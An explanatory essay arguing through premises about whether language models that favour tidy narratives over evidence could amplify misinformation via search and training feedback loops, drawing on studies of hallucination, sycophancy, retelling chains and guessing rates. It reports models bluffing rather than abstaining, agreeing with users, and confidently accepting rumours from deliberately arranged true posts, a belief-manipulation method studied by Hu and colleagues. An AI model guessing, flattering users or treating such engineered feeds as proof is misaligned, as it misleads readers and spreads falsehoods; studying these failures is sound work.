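# How AI Models That Favour Narratives over Facts Could Reinforce Misinformation

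## The argument in five premises

In a misinformation feedback loop, a published false statement becomes source material for later writing and so reappears with more apparent support. When AI is involved, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes the false statement. A person or an automated website publishes it, and the same model or another one later takes it in and repeats it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week. Some of what these systems write ends up in articles, posts and web pages, and models get much of their material from the web.

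One version of the argument focuses on narratives. A narrative links events, actors and causes into a connected whole, whether or not anyone has established the links. Many narratives are true. Narrative overfitting means accepting a conclusion because it ties true fragments together neatly. A model prone to it would tend to choose the best-connected account over the best-supported one, and its errors would read well, so readers might be slow to question them. If models then used those errors as evidence, the web could fill up with tidy accounts that nobody had checked. Whether this can happen depends largely on how models get their text.

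### Where a model's text comes from

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Developers set these weights through pre-training. They collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and feed the rest through the model. The model predicts each next word or fragment of a word, and the training program compares the prediction with what actually follows, then shifts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely next time. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in a fitting style. It has also picked up a great deal of information, since a model cannot reliably complete "the capital of Australia is" without something that works like knowledge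 of Canberra.

The prediction step does not check whether a sentence is true. If a thousand pages give the wrong date for a battle and fifty give the right one, then, all else equal, a model that predicts the wrong date will score better in pre-training.

Post-training then makes the base model usable. Developers train it further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward can come from people who compare answers and say which they prefer. For mathematics and computer code, it can come from a program that checks whether the answer is right. Such a check is much harder to build for claims about history or yesterday's news, so developers often have to rely on raters' judgement instead, and raters may like an answer because it is fluent.

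A model's weights contain no information about events later than its training text. Retrieval compensates by fetching documents, usually through web search, and giving them to the model as material for its answer. *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*, a guide for website owners that Google (2026) announced in May, describes how this works in Google's own products. The search system finds relevant, current pages in its index, the AI system reviews the information on them, and the answer appears with links to supporting pages. The model may first widen the search with further queries. In Google's example, when a user asks about a lawn full of weeds, the model also searches for herbicides, chemical-free weeding and prevention. Retrieval does not change the weights. The model uses the pages for one answer, and the process starts again with the next question.

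### Errors, hallucinations and misinformation

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and treat it as a special case of error, a category that also includes misspellings and miscounted letters. As an example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

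Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others, and if the training text gives a date only once, the model has little evidence to learn it from. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays, even when the text contains no errors. Post-training could in principle teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores an otherwise equal one that abstains. A feedback loop therefore does not need people to plant false statements, because a model can produce them even when its training text is accurate.

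Other writers reserve "hallucination" for output that has no basis in the training text or the prompt. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recounts how Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao counts this as a hallucination, but a person invented the bees and the model repeated the joke. Much of what happens in a feedback loop would be similar copying, in which one model invents something and later models reproduce the false page quite accurately. Even if models could be completely prevented from inventing things, they could still copy false claims that are already in their sources.

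Shao defines misinformation broadly as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the reason. Disinformation is the subset that someone spreads to deceive. (Some writers reserve "misinformation" for the unintended kind, which makes the two categories separate.) In Shao's account, a model has no intent to deceive, so a falsehood it generates by itself is only misinformation. A false report planted by a propaganda outfit is disinformation, but if a student shares a chatbot's summary of it in good faith, the student is spreading only misinformation.

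### Feedback that grows and feedback that fades

A feedback loop is any process whose output becomes part of its later input. For example, if someone coughs into a microphone placed in front of the loudspeaker it feeds, the cough comes out of the speaker and enters the microphone again. When the volume is high, each round trip multiplies the sound by more than one, so it quickly grows into a howl. This is amplifying feedback. When the volume is low enough that each trip multiplies the sound by less than one, the cough dies away, which is called damping feedback.

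A false claim also has a multiplier, which is the number of web pages that carry it after a round of copying and correcting, divided by the number that carried it before. If a hundred pages carry the claim at the start and the multiplier stays at 1.2, about 620 carry it after ten rounds. If the multiplier stays at 0.8, about 11 do. Anyone who argues that the loop reinforces misinformation therefore has to show both that AI-written text gets back to AI models and that the multiplier exceeds one, at least for some claims in some conditions.

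### The minister's extra name

Circular reporting, in which a piece of information seems to come from several independent sources but comes from only one, existed long before chatbots. Some very clear examples come from Wikipedia.

On Sunday 8 February 2009, the day before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg officially became Germany's economy minister, an anonymous prankster added "Wilhelm" to the ten given names in his Wikipedia entry. The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* reports that on Monday the tabloid Bild printed the full name, including Wilhelm, above a front-page headline asking whether anyone had to remember it. The news site Spiegel Online also ran the name, and later admitted that its writer had checked it only against Wikipedia, even though the news agency DPA had sent out a correct version.

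Wikipedia's own editors were quicker to question the odd name. Haase (2009), in *Wikipedia: Die erste Wissensquelle im Internet*, points out that someone on the entry's discussion page noticed it immediately and asked for a source. The name was removed, but Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) describes how it was then restored with one of the press stories as its reference. The Information Society's *Wikipedia: On Watch* identifies that reference as Spiegel Online. The entry now cited a respectable source that had itself relied on the prank.

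A careful reader who compared Wikipedia, Bild and Spiegel Online would have found that they agreed, but all three relied on one anonymous edit. This is called source dependence, where several documents appear independent but derive from one account. Wikipedia's main defence against invention is to require a source, but that requirement even helped the invented name return to Wikipedia, because by then a source existed.

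The error was trivial, and by 12 February the entry gave the right name again. People could check the name against an independent record, and the embarrassment of several large newspapers gave them a reason to do so. Haase blamed the journalists, arguing that copying is not research. It may also have mattered that an extra name suited the joke the papers were already telling about an aristocrat with too many names. That is a guess, though, and haste is enough to explain the mistake.

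### Two ways back to the model

Published text can reach a model through search or through training, and the companies treat these as separate uses. OpenAI's *Overview of OpenAI Crawlers* lists the programs that fetch web pages, including OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search answers, and GPTBot, which gathers text that may go into training. Site owners can admit one and refuse the other, but if they admit both, OpenAI may use a single visit for both purposes.

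New articles reach AI answers fastest through search. Google's AI answers can draw on a page only once it is in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary results. OpenAI says its search systems may take about 24 hours to adjust when a site changes its crawler permissions, which indicates the general pace but does not measure how soon a new article appears in an answer. ChatGPT can also open a page directly in response to a user's question, without waiting for a crawler. A reasonable estimate for the delay is hours to days. Corrections can spread about as fast. Once the publisher fixes the page and the search system fetches it again, the false version drops out of later answers, unless other sites have already copied it.

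Training takes months or more because developers have to gather and filter the text, pre-train for weeks or months, and then post-train and test the model before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues note that developers also update existing models by further fine-tuning, which shortens the wait for some material. A claim learned in training is harder to remove because it is stored somewhere in the model's weights rather than on a page that somebody can edit. It can also appear in an answer that cites nothing. Shao describes a possible "AI-on-AI" loop in which AI-generated inaccuracies pollute later training data, and links it to model collapse, the loss of quality or diversity in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones.

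The fast route can also supply the slow one with false claims. If a false page shapes AI answers this month and people publish those answers in their own articles, the crawler that gathers training text next spring may collect two hundred versions of the claim instead of one. Developers remove duplicates, but paraphrases may well get through.

### The premises

Put together, the argument that models could reinforce misinformation by favouring narratives over facts runs as follows.

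1. Models tend to favour a good narrative over the facts.
2. People take up what models say: they believe it, act on it or publish it.
3. The published text returns to models through search, and models use it in their answers.
4. The text also returns through training, and models learn its false claims as facts.
5. What returns outweighs what correction removes.

The premises carry different parts of the load, and the argument fails in a different way depending on which of them is false.

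If models had no leaning toward narratives, they would still make errors, and those errors could still circulate, as "Wilhelm" did despite being only a name and not a story. But the errors would look more like noise, such as scattered wrong dates and titles, and there would be less reason to expect many models to err in the same direction. Training models to look past a good story would then not address the actual fault.

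If people ignored model output, the loop might keep running between automated websites and the models that draw on them. But it would lose the material that people publish, and it would have little effect on public belief, where most of the harm occurs.

An error can return to AI models through search or training, and either route is enough to create a loop. If errors could return only through training, each would have to wait for the next round, giving editors and fact-checkers months to catch it. If search were the only route, an error would last in AI answers only as long as it stayed on the web, so correcting the pages would be enough. With neither route, only the older circular reporting among people would remain, with chatbots as another source of mistakes.

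Whether models reinforce misinformation depends on the last premise. If correction removes more than the return adds, each false claim fades, but newly invented ones keep replacing those that disappear. With a multiplier of 0.8 and a hundred new false pages in every round, the total settles at 500, because four hundred old pages survive each round and a hundred new ones join them. That could still be a serious nuisance, but it would not keep growing. With a multiplier above one, the total grows until something else stops it. One feared outcome is lock-in, in which a population and its models keep confirming the same beliefs, including false ones. The multiplier can also differ between claims. A minister's name is on record and many people have a reason to get it right, whereas a false account of an obscure event might last for years before anyone who knows better sees it.

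## What it means for a model to favour a narrative over the facts

In the first premise, a model "favours" a narrative when it asserts some claims more often than the evidence warrants, and does so because they complete a story. The word describes what the model writes and does not imply taste or feeling. Suppose a model reads that a factory closed in March and that its owner bought a yacht in April. If it writes in its summary that the owner closed the factory to pay for the yacht, it has added a motive that neither fact establishes.

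Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, study this failure under the name narrative overfitting. Their test has three conditions: every fragment is true, the fragments together do not establish some further claim, and the model accepts the claim anyway. But a model that is simply rash with evidence would meet all three. To show that stories are responsible, a researcher would have to give the model the same facts twice, once as a connected account and once as a plain list, and find that

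P(accept the claim | facts as a story) > P(accept the claim | same facts as a list).

If the two rates are equal, the model has a problem with evidence but not with narratives.

A model can also favour a narrative over the facts in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, it fills gaps in the evidence with whatever makes the best account. In the stronger sense, it contradicts what a source plainly states because something else fits the story better. The weaker sense is enough to feed a loop of misinformation, since early reports of almost any event are full of gaps.

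Confabulation is filling a gap with plausible, coherent but unsupported detail. The word comes from psychiatry, where it means producing false memories without intending to deceive. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, prefer it to "hallucination", partly because a language model has no senses that could mislead it. They define it as an impulse to arrange the available information into a self-consistent story even when there are too few details for one. Narrativity is a measure of how far a text has the properties of a story, such as agents, ordered events and a setting. It has no fixed relation to truth. For example, an accurate account of a shipwreck has much higher narrativity than an invented telephone number.

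### Guessing, agreeing and taking sides

A model can guess even when it has no story to complete. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, year and university, and all the titles and years were wrong. The titles looked plausible, but no chain of events made one wrong title fit better than another.

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model changes its answer to agree with the user. For example, a model might confirm that Sydney is the capital of Australia to a user who has just said so, but answer "Canberra" to a user who expresses no view. A model with a political slant responds to a claim according to whose side it helps. It might describe a tax cut as "relief" when one party proposes it and as a "giveaway" when the other does. It might also reject a very neat story that flattered the party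 it is slanted against.

When a chatbot gives an angry user a tidy story about a corrupt minister, it may be agreeing with the user, taking sides and overfitting a story all at once, so a single conversation usually won't show which of these faults is present. A tester can separate them by changing one thing at a time: the user's stated opinion, the names of the parties, or the arrangement of the facts.

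### Why training could produce the tendency

Kalai and colleagues explain why fitting a model to text produces plausible errors, and their argument goes further than the birthdays described earlier. They compare writing with an easier job, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Imagine a pile in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors drawn at random. Any language model can sort such a pile, because it assigns every statement a probability. The sorter accepts statements above a certain threshold and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that

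error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at the threshold. Both corrections are often small. With birthdays, for example, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is well under 1%, and pre-training tends to keep δ small. When both are small, a model that missorts 10% of statements should write errors at least about 20% of the time. If facts follow no pattern and the model has not seen them, it cannot sort them much better than chance, so by the formula it should write errors nearly all the time.

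The proof applies to any model fitted to a body of text, whether or not the model predicts one word at a time. People often blame hallucination on word-by-word prediction, but Kalai and colleagues remark that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

The result explains why errors sound plausible, but it applies to invented birthdays as well as invented motives, so it doesn't explain why a model would favour stories in particular. One possible reason is how people write. Someone who mentions an officer outside a building, and his death two sentences later, usually means the reader to connect the two. A model that fits human writing well should learn to make that connection, and in ordinary prose it would usually be right. The same habit would cause errors with a collection of separate reports that nobody meant to be connected. This is a conjecture, which the formula neither supports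 nor contradicts.

Post-training could strengthen the habit if raters like fluent answers. If one summary of the factory story gives the yacht as the motive and another notes that the reports give no reason for the closure, a rater with little time may well find the first more helpful. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded an AI company, calls current systems "plausibility engines". He argues that developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and finished tasks, and that any target other than truth will erode the truth. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement. However, Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training on human preferences reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which are often good stories. Raters may mark down stories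 they recognise as false but still reward those they have no time to check.

Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" add a third pressure by rewarding guesses and favouring exact answers. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. A model that has learned always to give an answer might also supply a motive when summarising a source that gives none.

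### How often models guess

A test can discourage guessing by penalising wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, awards one point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from answering, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above one half. The original test had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to software libraries. When it came out in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

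Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model did not get right, this is the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. "Guessing rate" would be a better name. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026, the lowest rate is 4%, achieved by both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

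Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest for knowledge on the same test, with 79% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it got about 12% wrong. It therefore answered wrongly on about 12 of the 21 percentage points it didn't get right, a guessing rate of about 57%. Fable 5.2 will seldom give a wrong answer to a random question from the test, but it guesses more often than not on the questions it can't answer.

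Developers can lower the rate. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI's own figures are much lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the launch page first gave hallucination rates of 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra, then changed them a few hours later to 9.4% and 2%. Astra can have rates of both 2% and 51% because OpenAI uses its own measure, while Artificial Analysis counts only hard questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

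None of these numbers measures a model's tendency to favour narratives. The test consists of questions about isolated facts, and a model with a guessing rate of zero on it could still turn true reports into an unsupported account.

### Are false answers more like stories?

Sui and colleagues looked for a link between falsehood and narrativity in three existing collections of short dialogue replies already labelled for hallucination. To score narrativity, they trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had sorted into stories and non-stories. The score, from 0 to 1, is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is a story. Given one story and one non-story, classifiers of this kind picked out the story about 81% to 85% of the time.

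| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Mean score, hallucinated | Mean score, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older language models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies scored higher than truthful ones in all three datasets, but the two groups' scores overlap. The standard deviation within each group is about 0.14 to 0.19. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random hallucinated reply from FaithDial outscores a random truthful one about 65% of the time. For HaluEval the figure is about 53%, hardly better than chance. There, the order also reverses at the cutoff for the most story-like quarter of each group, which is 0.759 for hallucinated replies and 0.768 for truthful ones.

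HaluEval is also the collection most relevant to chatbots. People wrote the original replies in FaithDial, so the larger gap there reflects people embellishing what they knew. Sui and colleagues also counted every FaithDial reply without a hallucination label as truthful, including generic and uncooperative ones. Replies such as polite refusals contain little narrative, which could account for part of the gap.

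Sui and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict the hallucination label from the narrativity score. Their coefficients imply that a reply with a score of 0 has about a 59% chance of carrying the label, and a reply with a score of 1 about a 73% chance. The association is real but modest, and detail alone could produce it, even if models have no tendency to favour stories. A reply full of people, places and events makes more claims than a short, dry one, so it has more chances to include something unsupported.

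Sui and colleagues argue that people use stories to make sense of incomplete information and that models do something similar. They argue that removing every hallucination might therefore also remove an ability that makes models useful, for instance in creative writing. This assumes that the same mechanism produces good stories and false answers, which a correlation alone cannot establish.

### Removing the story components

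In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption by switching off parts of a model. They used three small models: GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured narrativity as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5. Agency is how prominent the characters are and how actively they respond to events, event sequencing is how clear the order of events is, and world building is how vivid the setting is.

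The researchers first ran thousands of short passages from 18 genres through each model and looked for internal components that became more active as narrativity rose. The most useful were "features", recurring patterns of activity that a separate program extracts from the model's internal state. The researchers kept the features whose activity correlated with narrativity at 0.5 or higher, which left 1,211 in Llama, about 0.1% of the total. They then set those features to zero and compared the result with the effect of zeroing an equal number of random features.

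The features were clearly related to stories. Removing them made the models worse at predicting text, and the damage grew with the narrativity of the passage (a correlation of 0.83 to 0.86, against almost none when random features were removed). It also changed the stories the models wrote. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact Llama model wrote about a rider who swerved to avoid a car and hit a pothole. With its agency features removed, it began, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience", and then listed steps. Three of the authors also read 90 unlabelled pairs of Llama outputs, one written with the narrative features removed and the other with random features removed. In 78 pairs, at least two of them judged the output with random features removed to be more like a story.

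If the same features drove confabulation, their removal should have made the models more truthful. Liu and colleagues checked this on three hallucination tests, each of which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to a true or supported answer and a false or unsupported one. On TruthfulQA, which is made up of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points in Gemma and 2.5 in Llama compared with random removal, with a margin of error of 2.2 in both cases. On FaithDial it fell by 2.0 points in Gemma and barely moved in Llama. On BEGIN neither model changed by more than the margin of error. (GPT-2-Small was too weak for these tests.)

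So the experiment shows that these features help to produce stories, but leaves open whether they help to produce falsehoods. Liu and colleagues call the hallucination results mixed and suggest that narrative machinery may contribute to some kinds of error but not others. Choosing between two ready-made answers is also a poor substitute for free writing, where a model can invent. The features don't represent only storytelling, either. One Gemma feature with a very high correlation, 0.86, was automatically described as "punctuation and sentence endings".

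Removing the narrative features also made the models worse at choosing the right ending for a short English story. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points for Gemma and 6.4 for Llama relative to removing random features. Accuracy on elementary science questions did not fall by a comparable amount. Even if narrative features turn out to cause some confabulation, developers could not delete them without making models worse at following what happens to whom and why.

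### True fragments and an unsupported conclusion

Hu and colleagues tested models on reading instead of writing. They gave 14 models sets of posts about real events. Every post was true to the source material, but the arrangement suggested a rumour that the posts did not establish. The 1,090 rumours came from Twitter conversations about six news events of 2014 and 2015. Each model first read a set of posts without seeing the rumour, and reported what it concluded and how confident it was. It then saw the rumour and judged whether the posts supported it. The researchers ran this five times for each rumour with each model, and counted how often the model accepted the rumour.

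One of the rumours was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015. The feed's seven posts described, in order, the start of the attack, Merabet's presence outside, the spread of the hashtag #JeSuisAhmed and the confirmation of his death. The model judged the rumour true in all five runs, with a reported confidence of 0.92 in its first reading. Its explanation was that the timeline suggested an early encounter.

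According to the feed, Merabet was there when the attack began, and he died. Concluding that he was the "first victim" also requires either the times of all the deaths or a report that nobody died before him, and the feed contained neither. An officer can be at the door when an attack begins and still be the last to die. Merabet came near the start of the feed's account, and the model's answer treated his place in that account as his place in the order of deaths. This inference is invalid regardless of who died first.

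In another case, posts about the siege of a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the model accepted that there were 13 hostages, although nothing showed that everyone counted was a hostage. The models did not accept every claim. In the example that Hu and colleagues give from Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view in 2015, the model rejected a rumour about a pending Kremlin announcement, citing a lack of credible evidence.

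Overall, 12 of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the time, with Claude-3-Haiku the highest at 91.5%. The two exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B at 55.4% and Claude-4.5-Haiku at 42.4%. Models often accepted with high confidence. Asking two small models to reason step by step raised acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours, from 67.8% to 70.9% in one and from 74.9% to 81.7% in the other. A majority vote among five runs of the same model still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the model family. All five runs had read the same feed, so their agreement was weak evidence, like that of Bild and Spiegel Online on the minister's extra name.

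Hu and colleagues tested whether three small models would accept 158 of the rumours without the feeds. With the feeds, the models judged 57% to 89% of these rumours true. Without the feeds, they judged 6% to 20% true when answering from general knowledge, and at most 5.5% when instructed to go by the evidence. Replacing the real names in the feeds with fictional ones, with the rest of the text unchanged, moved the rates by little more than one percentage point. The models' acceptance of the rumours therefore came mostly from the feeds.

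The definition also requires that the model's belief in the rumour came from the story in the feeds, which is harder to show. The best evidence is an experiment with single posts. Six models each picked the post that, on its own, did most to make a rumour seem true. When Hu and colleagues deleted this post from its feed, an average of 15.5% of all verdicts changed from true to not true, compared with 4.8% when they deleted a random other post. But when they inserted the same post into ordinary reporting about the same event, belief in the rumour did not consistently rise. The post had its effect mainly when it appeared with the others, as one would expect if the connected account produced the belief. However, the experiment did not directly compare a story with a list of the same facts, and Hu and colleagues had selected these feeds because the feeds had already misled another model.

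### How far the result reaches

Hu and colleagues had the feeds built to mislead, and acceptance depended heavily on how carefully this was done. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, it was 77.0% with the full method and 26.8% with a much simpler one. The headline rates therefore estimate what a determined manipulator could achieve, not how often a model goes wrong on ordinary news. The study also had no human readers for comparison, and many people would probably conclude from the same feeds that Merabet died first.

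Some of the rumours may also be true. The collection mixes claims that turned out false with claims that nobody ever settled, so an acceptance rate of 70% does not mean that models believed falsehoods 70% of the time. This objection does less damage than it seems to, because the question was whether the posts supported the claim, and a claim can be true without support from a particular set of posts. The wording of the answers is a bigger worry. The models could answer only "true" or "false". A reader who thought that the posts made the rumour likelier without proving it had no suitable answer, and some of the acceptance may be due to that. (Hu and colleagues added "uncertain" only when they tested a monitor that checks the evidence.)

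The models Hu and colleagues tested were from 2024 and 2025, well behind the best ones today. Among Anthropic's small models, acceptance fell with each generation tested, from 91.5% for Claude-3-Haiku to 76.7% for Claude-3.5-Haiku and 42.4% for Claude-4.5-Haiku. Larger models did not consistently do better, and in the Qwen2.5 family they accepted more. Claude 4.5 Haiku also had the lowest guessing rate when Artificial Analysis launched its test in 2025. This is only one model, but the result is consistent with the idea that a readiness to say the evidence is not enough protects against both faults. If so, the guessing rates of newer models may be a rough guide to how they would handle Hu's feeds. Those rates differ widely, so AI models should not all be assumed to have the same weakness.

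Despite these objections, the weaker version of the premise still holds for the models in the study. When someone arranged true material to suggest a link, the models often treated the link as established, and did so confidently. The experiment provides little evidence about the stronger version, because it did not test whether the models would favour a good story over a source that flatly denied it.

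In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested models in conditions closer to ordinary reporting, with documents that nobody had arranged to mislead. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They then put the kinds of questions a reporter might ask to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the user's documents. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. One person did all the marking, and the sample is too small for exact rates.

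The tools seldom got names or figures wrong. More often, they added interpretations that the documents did not support or turned one person's opinion into a general fact, as when they presented a senator's view from a hearing about the dangers of TikTok as fact. In one answer, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, which the document it cited did not mention. This is narrative overfitting in practice, because the answer connects two real things with an invented motive. Many of the other errors did not involve a narrative, such as a baseless remark that an article was "written for a general audience". Hagar and colleagues warn that mistakes of interpretation are harder to spot than a wrong name or date, because they sound plausible and match what the reader expects. An editor could have checked every name and number in the answer about the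 ban and still approved it for publication.

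## What survives when models retell what other models wrote

Hu and Hagar each studied single models answering from one set of documents. In a feedback loop, the answer becomes a source. A news site might publish a model's summary, a second site might have another model rewrite it, and a chatbot might condense the rewrite for a user who never sees the original. Each step can lose some of the detail that shows how well supported a claim is.

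Psychologists study this kind of drift with a transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant receives only the previous participant's retelling, as in the children's game of telephone. Researchers keep every version, so they can see where a detail disappeared. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) credits the psychologist Frederic Bartlett with introducing the design in 1932. Chains of three people are standard, according to *From Storytelling to Facebook*, but researchers can make chains of models much longer.

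### The library story

For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news story about a made-up plan by the City of Riverside to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. They marked 26 details in it, including names, sums, dates, quotations and hedges (words such as "likely" that signal uncertainty). They gave the story to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the earlier step, then received the resulting message and the same instruction. The researchers ran 100 of these chains, each with 100 retellings.

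On average, 8.8 of the 26 details (34%) remained at the end. Most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings, after which the count stayed near nine. The text shrank to about 50 words. Finally, Ghafouri and Ferrara told the model to present the information to a human reader, but this restored almost none of the lost details because the model had only the shortened text to work from.

| Type of detail | Still present after 100 retellings | Retellings until half had gone |
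|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | more than 100 |
| Sums of money and quantities | over 50% | more than 100 |
| Organisation | 50% | more than 100 |
| Names of people | 25–50% | 7 to 57 |
| Dates | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote count | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotes, claims, hedges, durations | under 25% | 1 to 3 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara call the surviving details "narrative anchors", but the label fits only partly. A story needs its characters, and at least half of the people's names disappeared. Quantities, the category that includes the added floor area, survived better, so what remains looks more like a list of facts than a story. For misinformation, the losses matter more than what survived, because readers need the quotes, hedges and speakers' names to judge whether a claim deserves belief.

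In the original story, Robert Tran, a councilman who had voted against the plan, argued that the budget was "likely to increase". He pointed to a 2019 parks project that had gone 40% over budget. If a retelling drops "likely" and the next one drops Tran, an opponent's prediction becomes a statement that the budget will rise.

One of the final texts, which Ghafouri and Ferrara print in full, shows something close to this. It says that the library project "faces significant risks", including a high probability of delays and potential overruns of up to 40%. The article no longer mentions Tran and presents his argument as its own assessment. The 40% figure originally described the parks project, but here it is a forecast for the libraries. The text also gives the start of work as January 2024, where the original had only "January", and the invented year lengthens a two-year project to two years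 and eight months.

The moved figure is a small example of narrative overfitting. One project went over budget and a critic feared that another would, and the retelling combined these into a risk estimate that nobody had made. A check that only looks for "40%" would presumably count the figure as a surviving detail, so the 34% may overstate how much survived the chain.

Some of Ghafouri and Ferrara's own examples contradict their conclusion that models delete information without replacing it, although the conclusion holds for the average length of the library texts. One chain started with a short post by someone who was moving to Seattle for a job and whose last day at the old one was 15 March. After 100 retellings and the final rewrite, 15 March had become the start date of the new job. The person was also looking for housing in three named areas, and it had to be near the light rail line.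 The original post didn't mention housing. Ghafouri and Ferrara print only one final text for each post, so we can't tell how often such changes happened.

### A pull towards moderate confidence

Ghafouri and Ferrara found that repeated retelling by models brought texts to a similar level of assertiveness rather than simply exaggerating them. They used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious called the link "speculative", while the boldest called weight loss "a biological certainty". On a scale from 0 to 10 for assertive wording, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 retellings, all ten had average scores near 4.4 and within 0.6 points of one another. The cautious texts gained up to 1.8 points and the assertive ones lost up to 2.6.

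The model removed hedges, but it also toned down overstatement. This helps when a source exaggerates. Readers who rely on the wording to tell a rumour from an established fact, however, will struggle to do so, because after enough retellings both are stated with moderate confidence.

The retold version of one cautious text also shows how a hedge can turn into an explanation. The original said that any effect on calories was speculative and that "preferences might simply shift elsewhere". The retelling said that recent research suggested sweeteners might disappoint because people typically made up for the saved calories later in the day. The source contained neither this explanation nor any research to support it.

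Perez and colleagues call the point that such chains move towards an attractor, and they give a way to measure the pull. Suppose a text has some measurable property, such as length. They fit a straight line that predicts its value at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

end value = I + s × start value.

If s lies between −1 and 1, and the final text of each chain starts another, the values approach I/(1 − s), which is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. At a strength of 1, the starting text has no effect on the result, and at 0, the differences between starting texts persist in full. For the sweetener texts, the average gap between the five more cautious ones and the five more assertive ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which gives a rough estimate of about 0.08 for s and about 0.9 for the strength.

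Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. The pull towards a common level was strongest for toxicity, which soon fell close to zero. GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. A chain that mixes several companies' models may therefore not drift the way a chain of Gemini copies does.

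### What readers got from the retold texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each of several reading experiments. Some read an original text and others a version that had gone through 100 retellings and the final rewrite. On four factual questions about the library story, readers of the original got 81% right and readers of the retold version got 42%.

Most readers of the retold version knew how much the city would spend (78%) and how many residents supported the plan (88%). Only 2% knew how many jobs it would create, and 1% knew who had called the timeline unrealistic. The retold version contained neither answer, so the lower score reflects missing information more than poor memory. Any summary of that length would have left out some details, and the experiment didn't include a human editor's summary for comparison.

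The 1% is still oddly low. The question offered three names and, as printed, no option for "not stated", so blind guessing should have produced about 33%. Most readers probably chose the mayor, the only person named in the retold text. If so, omitting Tran's name led them to attribute Tran's criticism to the mayor, who in the original story intended to sign the measure.

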